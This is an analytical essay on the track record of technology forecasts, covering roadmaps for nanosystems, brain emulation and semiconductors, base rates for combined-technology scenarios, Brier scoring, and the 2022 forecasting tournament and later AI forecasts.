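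The physical statements may also have been harder to get right. Some were very specific, such as one about a crewed vehicle that an airframe would carry at up to 200 km/h for more than 1,500 km. The physical list also contained two pairs of contradictory statements, because the sources disagreed, and at most one statement in each pair could be right. In one pair, the first statement predicted a powerful laser weapon on aircraft and the second predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Without these four statements, the physical average would be between 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87. The effect of specific wording is harder to measure, because no one has rated the statements for difficulty.

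Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious" and suspect differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies. Maturity is a plausible reason, but they did not record how mature each technology was when the forecast was made. Fye and colleagues recorded nine features of each forecast, including its method and time horizon, but could not explain from their data why forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate.

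Robots also blur the boundary between physical and informational technologies. They are machines that act on matter, but much of their recent improvement has come from sensors and software. Similarly, the new part of many weapons for hitting targets out of sight was often the guidance, and forecasts about these weapons scored higher than those in any other physical category. So a forecaster should classify a link by what still has to improve. For a delivery drone, the remaining problem is informational if it already flies well and only needs to recognise addresses, but physical if it needs a battery with three times the capacity.

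### From a hit rate to a starting estimate

The forecaster should start with the study whose test is closest to the wording of the link. Kott and Perconti's study is the closest for "a complete system passes its tests by 2035", and Mullins's 37% is closer for "the system first appears between 2032 and 2038". Links about adoption, such as "a tenth of factories use the system", need a separate base rate. Neither study fits them, because Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored adoption.

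For readiness by a deadline, about 0.85 is a reasonable start for an informational technology, since Albright found 80% and Kott and Perconti 87%.

For a physical technology, the evidence is more mixed. Kott and Perconti's figure is 0.65, Albright's are 0.5 or lower, and the transport forecasts did even worse, so 0.5 to 0.65 is a sensible starting range. The samples are also small, and with only 43 physical statements, chance could easily move the average to between about 0.5 and 0.8.

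The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the technology. One way is to turn the probability into odds, the chance that the technology arrives divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.65 gives odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.86. Suppose a prototype already works, and the forecaster judges that working prototypes are twice as common among technologies that later arrive on time as among those that don't. The odds double to 3.71, a probability of 0.79. If the evidence were instead half as common among technologies that arrive on time, the odds would halve and the probability would fall to 0.48.

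The factor of two is a judgement, but writing it down lets other people dispute it. It should reflect only what is unusual about the case. Ordinary delays and technical trouble don't justify lowering the estimate, because most new machines run into them and the hit rate already includes them. A design that needs a material nobody has made is a better reason. The source of a forecast can also justify a lower estimate, since military programme managers competing for money have incentives to exaggerate, as *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes.

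### A worked illustration

Imagine a scenario that needs three new technologies by a deadline: software that runs a factory without staff, a new kind of industrial robot arm, and a much lighter power source. The software is informational, and the arm and power source are physical. Kott and Perconti's averages give 0.87 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.37. Other studies give very different answers:

| Source of the rates | Calculation | Result |
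|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti, ready by the deadline | 0.87 × 0.65 × 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Albright, with 0.5 for physical fields | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Mullins, near the predicted date | 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Fye and colleagues, more than ten years ahead | 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14 | 0.003 |

The highest result is more than 100 times the lowest, mainly because the bottom two rows require all three technologies to arrive close to their predicted dates. The top two rows apply to scenarios with a deadline.

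The 0.37 figure comes from average marks, so it is not the probability of any real scenario. Half marks for a statement do not mean a 50% chance that a technology will exist. The figure would rise to 0.46 if every statement with at least half marks counted as a success, and fall to 0.33 if only those with more than half did.

The calculation also multiplies the separate probabilities as if the links were independent. If they are not, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.65 given the same three figures. For example, better factory software might speed up the design of the robot arm, which would raise the arm's conditional probability above 0.65.

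The figure covers only whether the technologies are ready. For a risk scenario to happen, someone would also have to build and use them, and the safeguards would have to fail. The scored forecasts contain no base rate for those steps. Kott and Perconti also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, so their averages are weak evidence about a scenario that combines AI with biology.

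## How past roadmaps for combined technologies turned out

The hit rates in the previous section come mostly from forecasts of single technologies. A stacked claim depends on several, so past plans for combining technologies are a closer comparison, although there are far fewer of them. Four worth checking are the list of benefits in the 2002 NBIC report and three *roadmaps*, which are published plans that set out the stages people expect a technology to go through, often with dates.

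### Twenty benefits in twenty years

The NBIC report listed twenty benefits that converging technologies could bring in 10 to 20 years. They included instant access to information, better materials, longer-lasting bodies and profitable use of the resources of the Moon and asteroids. *Carried Away with Convergence*, a review published in The New Atlantis the same year, compared the report's tone to that of a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000.

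Each sentence in the list describes what "will" happen, but the report adds a much weaker claim, that any of these visions *could* become real within 20 years, given the right decisions and investments. Because the report never specified which decisions would be right, a defender can blame wrong decisions for any benefit that fails to arrive. Even if any one of the benefits is achievable, it doesn't follow that all of them will arrive.

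Despite this defence, the table below grades ten of the twenty claims as if they were plain predictions. That is harsh on the report, but many readers take such lists as forecasts. The choice of claims and the grades are this reference's own. "Met" means most of the people concerned ordinarily use what the claim describes. "Partly" means one major part is in ordinary use and another is missing. "Not met" means the claim got no further than niche products or demonstrations. The first five rows depend mainly on informational technologies and the last five mainly on physical ones.

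| Claim | Technologies needed | State in 2022 | State now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant access to information anywhere, in a form that suits the person | Networks, phones, search, AI | Partly: search was everywhere, but a third of people were offline and little was tailored | Met: most people are online, and chatbots adapt their answers |
| Cooperation across language and distance | Video calls, machine translation | Met: both were free and common | Met |
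| Wearable sensors that report on health, pollutants and local businesses | Sensors, small computers | Partly: watches tracked heart rhythm, but few people wore pollution sensors | Partly: no major change |
| Far more useful robots and software agents, in tune with human goals | AI, robotics | Not met: voice assistants followed simple commands | Partly: AI agents do long pieces of computer work, but few homes have a capable robot |
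| Faster, more reliable learning for people of all abilities | Teaching software, cognitive science | Not met: test scores fell in many countries during the pandemic | Partly: AI tutors are common, and some trials found faster learning |
| Homes, aircraft and machines made of adaptive materials with exactly the desired properties | Nanotechnology, materials science | Not met: adaptive materials stayed in niches | Not met |
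| Treatments that compensate for many disabilities and eradicate some | Implants, prostheses, gene therapy | Partly: cochlear implants were common, but no disability had disappeared | Partly: gene editing now treats sickle-cell disease |
| Control of human, animal and plant genetics, with wide ethical agreement | Biotechnology | Partly: farmers grew modified crops, but people disagreed about editing embryos | Partly: no agreement yet |
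| Safe, cheap and fast transport, using machines built from the nanoscale up | Live traffic data, vehicle design, nanotechnology | Partly: drivers had live traffic data, but over a million people a year died on the roads | Partly: some cities also have driverless taxis |
| Efficient launches, robot-built bases and profitable space resources | Rockets, robotics, mining | Partly: companies reused rockets, but nobody had built a base or mined anything | Partly: the same parts are missing |

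By 2022 only one of the ten claims had fully come true, and now two have. Most of the rest are rated "partly" because each joins several developments with "and". Three independent physical links that each scored 0.65, the average in Kott and Perconti's study, would all hold only 27% of the time, so it is not surprising that most of the claims did not fully come true. The claim about space has three links, and only the first has held. Its last link also depends on more than technology, since mining an asteroid is profitable only if somebody will pay more for the material than it costs to fetch.

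### Did the physical claims do worse?

If "partly" counts as half a mark, the informational and physical claims both averaged 0.4 at the 2022 deadline. The informational average has since risen to 0.7, while the physical average is still 0.4. The only two claims that fully came true are informational.

This supports the same conclusion as the scored forecasts but adds little evidence. If two successes fell at random among ten claims, both would land in the informational half 22% of the time. The three grades that improved after 2022 (access to information, agents and learning) all improved because large language models spread, so they count as one piece of evidence in favor of informational technology rather than three. A different judge could also change the result by giving the space claim no marks, since its most striking part is the mining.

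The table does support the narrower conclusion that the missing parts of the claims about materials, transport and space are mostly things somebody would have to make in a new way, such as adaptive materials, nanoscale machines and robot-built bases. The parts that did arrive, such as live traffic data, were often informational.

### The 2007 nanosystems roadmap

The NBIC list had no intermediate stages, which makes it hard to see where a claim went wrong. *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap from Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute, included such stages. Battelle is a research company that helps run several US national laboratories, and Foresight was founded to promote nanotechnology. The roadmap came out of workshops at three of those laboratories. Its goal was *atomically precise manufacturing*, or making structures with a specific arrangement of atoms under programmable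 control.

Two methods already existed in 2007. Researchers could push atoms around on a crystal surface with the tip of a scanning microscope, which gave them patterns of about 100 atoms, one at a time. They could also use the machinery of living cells to make proteins and DNA structures, the largest with about a million atoms. The contributors expected the two lines of work to meet in *productive nanosystems*, tiny machines that build other atomically precise things. They gave each stage a range of years, which become these dates when counted from 2007:

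| Stage | Dates | Expected capability | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 2009–2017 | Self-assembled DNA and protein systems of 10 million atoms; arrays of tips that build layered crystals | DNA structures passed this size; tip arrays are still experimental |
| Level 1 | 2012–2022 | Artificial machines that build polymers; products of 100 million atoms, made by the gram | DNA structures reached this size by 2017; no general-purpose artificial builder exists |
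| Level 2 | 2017–2032 | Nanoscale machines that build solids from small molecules | Not reached |
| Level 3 | 2022–2037 | Arrays of such machines, with products as complex as the large-scale products of 2007 | Not reached |

The roadmap's forecasts held up well wherever progress meant making larger versions of something that already worked. Researchers kept improving DNA structures and became much better at designing proteins. But the work has not made the step from biological materials to solids, as nobody has publicly shown a nanoscale machine that builds ceramics or metals to order. The forecasts for Levels 2 and 3 have not failed yet, because their dates run to 2032 and 2037. A further stage, for large arrays, has a range of "15 – 30+" years, so it has no end date that could be missed.

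The roadmap from Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute argued from physics that a mechanism 100 nanometres across could move thousands to millions of times a second, fast enough to process its own mass in a day or less. This argument describes how a finished machine would perform but does not explain how to build the first one. The roadmap acknowledges that "the absence of concrete designs" limits any conclusion about development times and costs. In Nordmann's terms, it made a case for physical possibility but not yet for technical possibility. The dates in its table are much easier to quote than this caveat, which appears several pages later.

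They also predicted that keeping up Moore's law would require wider use of atomic precision, "probably in the next 15 years or less". Since 2007, chipmakers have instead made progress with finer lithography, new transistor shapes and films deposited one atomic layer at a time, so other methods have met the demand that was expected to drive the technology's development. Depositing films this way controls their thickness very precisely, but it is far from placing each atom to order.

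### The 2008 brain emulation roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, sets out a path to software that copies a particular brain so faithfully that it behaves like the original. In the paper, an *emulation* reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, while a *simulation* needs only to reproduce the results. The project combines three capabilities: scanning a brain in fine detail, translating the scans into a model, and running the model on a computer.

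The milestones climb from small brains to large ones. They begin with a simple animal that has a fixed set of nerve cells, such as the worm *C. elegans*, and continue with an insect or snail that can learn, then a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. Sandberg and Bostrom gave these milestones no dates of their own. They calculated when computers would be powerful enough, and the answer depended on how much detail an emulation needs:

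| Level of detail | Operations per second, human brain | Year if ordinary computers set the pace | Year if supercomputers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of simple spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical model of each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that if an electrical model of the brain is detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

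The computing forecast was good. The first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations per second on the standard test did so in 2022, three years late on an eleven-year forecast. That error is just within the 30% allowance that Mullins used. The price was wrong, however. The table gives these years for a budget of $1 million, but the supercomputer column starts from the fastest machine of 2008, which Sandberg and Bostrom put at about $100 million. By their own price formula, 10^18 operations per second would not cost $1 million until around 2026.

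Scanning has also improved a lot. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of tracing one neuron and its connections fell from $16,500 for the worm, whose wiring diagram appeared in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. They can also record about a hundred times as much information from living neurons at any moment as they could in 2008.

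Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in detail by 2025 was a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would add $7–21 billion. AI has since reduced the correction work so much that, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, correcting a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as imaging it.

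### The step from structure to function

None of this has produced an emulation of even the worm, which has only 300 neurons and whose wiring diagram is forty years old. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a model that crawls but, unlike real worms, does not learn. A wiring diagram isn't enough to build an emulation because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or what the chemicals that drift between neurons do. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons and measured the response in 23,433 pairs, the signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested. Nobody can measure these effects directly at scale in most brains. By 2025, no one had simultaneously recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of any animal's neurons.

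Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and funding for scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues report that raw processing power is no longer the main hardware problem, even for mammals, and that the shortage of data is more fundamental. Inferring function from structure also remains unsolved. The 2008 roadmap listed how much of a neuron's function can be deduced from a scan as an open question, and included a demonstration among its milestones. However, the headline date was based on the part that was easiest to extrapolate.

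They were less accurate in claiming that the field had no obvious bottleneck because its technologies could all advance together. The technologies did advance together, but one of them still held back the field as a whole.

Whether a milestone has been met can depend on how it was worded. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons, making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this fly cannot form memories. The 2008 milestone was an invertebrate emulation "with learning", and one suggested test was to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the copy remembered. Eon's fly would therefore meet a milestone worded "a simulated fly walks", but not the original one.

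Realistic walking is also a poor test of a simulated brain. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd experiment that connected the wiring diagram of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. An artificial neural network learned to translate the worm's output into leg movements, and the result walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the translation layer can evidently produce behavior that viewers credit to the brain. A similar problem arose in September 2026, when a new map of the male fly's nervous system made videos of virtual flies playing games popular. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code and found that most of the demos did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One demo's fly had been trained so heavily on a single music track that it could not play any other.

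The roadmap's final date could still be met. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", which could mean mid-century or somewhat later. The mammal milestones are more likely to be missed, since "one to two decades earlier" means roughly 2030 to 2040.

### The semiconductor roadmap

The US Semiconductor Industry Association published the first roadmap for computer chips in the early 1990s. Later that decade, industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, and it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute recommended it as a model for nanotechnology because it coordinated all the groups whose tools a new generation of chips needs.

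Each edition looked about 15 years ahead and set numerical targets for things such as the size of features on a chip. A target was marked white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew how to reach it in a factory. The final edition came out in 2016, and a successor under the engineering association IEEE continues the work.

The industry met its targets for feature size for a long time, and often beat them. The 1994 edition predicted chips with features of 180 nanometres in 2001 and 130 nanometres in 2004, but manufacturers reached these sizes in about 1999 and 2001. Companies knew the schedule their rivals were working to and had a strong reason to get there first, so the roadmap helped cause the progress it predicted.

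The industry missed other targets badly. The 2001 edition projected chip clock speeds of nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016. Clock speeds instead levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat, and desktop processors in 2016 ran at around 4 gigahertz. The industry also expected to move to larger silicon wafers, 450 millimetres across, in about 2012, but gave up the plan. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which draws finer patterns, entered mass production more than a decade later than early editions had projected.

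Overall progress continued despite these failures because chipmakers found substitutes. When clocks stopped getting faster, they put several processors on one chip. While they waited for extreme ultraviolet light, they drew fine patterns with the old light in several passes. The industry needed more computing for the money, and it could get that in several ways.

### What separated success from failure

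Having a working prototype may explain why the chip roadmap turned out differently from the other two. Every new generation of chips started from one that factories were already producing. The other two roadmaps started with no device that did what they aimed for, only evidence from nature that their goals were possible. Living cells contain machines that build molecules, and, as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out, brains themselves prove that a physical system can do what brains do. These examples show that no law of nature forbids the goals, but they gave engineers nothing to improve. The nanosystems contributors did have prototype DNA structures and microscope tips, which improved roughly as they hoped.

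Measured trends also helped. Forecasts that extended past trends in feature size, computing power and the cost of tracing a neuron did fairly well. No trend leads from DNA structures to machines that build ceramics, so the dates for Level 2 could come only from judgement. But a trend can stop because of something it doesn't measure, as clock speed did when heat limited it after decades of increases.

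Chipmakers also had customers, whose payments for each generation of chips funded the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But money alone is not enough. The EU's Human Brain Project received roughly €1 billion over a decade from 2013 and took over goals from Blue Brain, an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent brain. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected.

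Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies brain emulation needs by who would fund them. Computing had a mass market, and microscopy had research funding and some commercial uses. A few tasks, such as measuring function from images and estimating the properties of neurons automatically, had hardly any use outside brain emulation. They wrote that this last group would be the hardest to forecast and would need the most support. Eighteen years later, computing is close to their trend, microscopy has improved a great deal, and the specialised tasks are holding the project back. This prediction is one of the best in the roadmap, though it did not include a date.

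The best explanation for the stalls is that each plan needed a step nobody yet knows how to perform. Nanosystems required building solids with tiny machines, and brain emulation required working out function from structure. The semiconductor roadmap also had such steps, in its red cells, but chipmakers could usually reach the same goal another way. A missing step seems most damaging when the plan has no substitute for it.

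This explanation is useful to forecasters because these roadmaps marked the unsolved steps at the time, as a red cell, an absence of designs or an open question about scans, so finding them doesn't require hindsight. A forecaster can look for places where a plan's own supporters admit they don't know how something will be done, and make each one a separate link. Its starting estimate should be below the 0.5 to 0.65 suggested for physical technologies in general, since many of those already had a known way forward. How far below is a matter of judgement. Halving the odds of a link at 0.5 gives 0.33, and a larger cut is reasonable if the scenario has no substitute for the step.

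The same check applies to scenarios in which an AI system supplies the missing step. Scenarios of AI takeover through nanotechnology, for instance, usually assume the AI would work out how to build the machines that the 2007 contributors could not design. That assumption may be right, but it is a separate step in the scenario and needs its own probability.

### The limits of a few cases

Three roadmaps are too few to establish which of the four explanations matters most. The semiconductor industry had working prototypes, measured trends, paying customers and substitutes for blocked steps, so its success doesn't separate the effect of one from the others. A convincing test would need cases with only some of these advantages, such as a well-funded industry that started without a prototype.

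The three cases also don't give a usable base rate. Even if we count the semiconductor roadmap as a success and the other two as failures, and treat all three as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. But the nanosystems and brain emulation roadmaps both have years to run, so they can't yet be counted as failures, and the three plans aren't independent. Sandberg and Bostrom based their dates on progress in computer chips and expected molecular nanotechnology to speed up brain emulation. Robert Freitas, who works on molecular manufacturing, took part in both workshop projects.

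The comparison is even less fair because the semiconductor roadmap had a new edition or update almost every year, so its editors could correct a target before it failed. The other two roadmaps were self-described first drafts, and people still judge them by dates their contributors chose in 2007 and 2008. For a fair comparison, someone would have to score every target in one early semiconductor edition, including those for clock speeds and wafers, and ignore later corrections.

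## What forecasting tournaments show about who predicts well and where they err

The roadmaps gave dates but hardly any probabilities, so nobody can check whether the forecasts were overconfident. In a *forecasting tournament*, people give probabilities and the organisers score them against what happened. The scores also show which kinds of development people expect too soon or too late.

### How to score a probability

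A tournament question needs a deadline and a judge, just as each link in a scenario does. Participants submit a probability, and many tournaments let them read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. After the deadline, the organisers check the outcome and score the forecasts.

The usual choice is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

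Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that a regulator will approve a brain implant by 2030. If the regulator approves it, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If not, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

Exaggerating or hedging worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.95 instead raises the expected score to about 0.27, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. A scoring rule is called *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

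A forecaster's overall score is an average over many questions, so it depends on how hard those questions were. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes ForecastBench, a contest between AI systems and people that adjusts Brier scores for difficulty when participants answer different questions. On its leaderboard in late 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI system scored 0.101 (lower is better).

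The Brier score is less useful for rare disasters. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference too small to notice among other questions. If it does happen, both score close to 1. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts better (4.6 against 6.9), but only if the disaster happens.

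### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related technologies, with deadlines from 2024 to the end of the century. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. That tournament's questions were mainly about geopolitics and resolved fairly soon.

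By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
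|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If the olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84 (lower is better). Someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

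One surprise proves little, since an event with a probability of 25% should happen a quarter of the time. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these four were not independent, because the same rapid progress in language models drove all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The real joint probabilities were higher, but no higher than the smallest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

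Forecasters instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 megatonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 megatonnes and experts 0.60, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

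In all six cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. That made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect general optimism about technology rather than better knowledge of AI. The errors also fit the earlier finding that forecasts are more accurate for informational technologies than for physical ones, at least in that the physical technologies arrived later than forecast. But two climate questions are weak evidence for this, and carbon capture depends on subsidies and customers as well as engineering.

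### People against simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap as large as that between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

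However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is therefore of limited use to a risk analyst, because anyone who predicts "no nuclear attack" each year will have an excellent record until an attack happens.

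The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. It may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Averaging people's forecasts gives a better Brier score than those people get on average. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.24, but their mean forecast of 0.4 scores 0.16. If it does happen, their scores average 0.44 and the mean forecast scores 0.36. When forecasts differ, the mean always beats the average individual score by the variance of the forecasts (here 0.08). The median, 0.3, isn't guaranteed to do so, but one extreme forecast can't move it far.

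Neither method can remove an error that everybody shares. If all five people are unaware that AI is about to improve quickly, their median forecast won't reflect it.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Experts and superforecasters differed much more about the distant future than about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6% and the median superforecaster's as 1%. They disagreed most about AI.

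The organisers hoped that short-run scores would eventually show which group to believe, but so far they haven't. The correlations between accuracy on questions resolved by 2025 and views on long-run risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much, even though the tournament paid people for persuasive explanations. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but their skill at predicting beliefs doesn't show that those estimates are more accurate.

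The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between 6% and 1% may therefore partly reflect who took part and who stayed.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that. For an improbable link in a scenario, it is worth asking for the estimate in both forms and investigating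 any large difference.

### What has happened since

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, surveys a larger group about AI every month. It started with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and also includes about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Most of its questions have deadlines in 2027 or later, but some forecasts already look too low.

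Experts have underestimated AI progress most clearly in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more on its three easier tiers by then. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

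The panel also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The experts' median estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. People with low estimates argued that a prize problem can take up a whole career, whereas olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Those with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away.

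In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Four years earlier, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of matching the best school students at mathematics by mid-2025. Hassabis's predicted date was nearly right, although a different company solved the problem.

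Even so, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so a proof published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes cutting his 2027 estimate to 2% after finding this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. People who gave low probabilities for 2027 will get good scores whether or not they understood AI. Before using a tournament forecast for a link in a risk scenario, a forecaster should check that the question's resolution criteria match what the scenario requires, which in this case is the ability to solve the problem, with or without the prize.

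Forecasters have also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the hard problems on a coding test called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages make it look.

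A better measure is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

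People don't always underestimate AI, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who had made forecasts about 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
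| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did better than the 2022 participants on most of the tests, probably because they looked only a year ahead and followed AI closely. They did worst on revenue and public opinion, so someone who is good at predicting what AI can do may be a poor judge of a link in a scenario that depends on how people will use AI or react to it.

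### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now supply estimates too. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the Institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters.

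The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so it relies on statistical estimates to account for the time since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts the limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In separate contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, reviewed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, professionals clearly outperformed AI systems in the second quarter of 2025.

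An AI system may also repeat an opinion the forecaster has already counted. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the current odds from prediction markets, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those odds. Adding such an answer to the market's forecast would count the same evidence twice.

### Why the record can't settle everything

Thirty-eight questions are too few to rank people reliably. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, in a tournament with 50 questions, someone who reports the true probabilities would lose 24% of the time to someone who adds a good deal of random error to them. Rankings are even less reliable when the questions are related. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament provide little more evidence than one or two independent results would.

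The resolved questions are also a biased sample of the 172, because they had early deadlines. More will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

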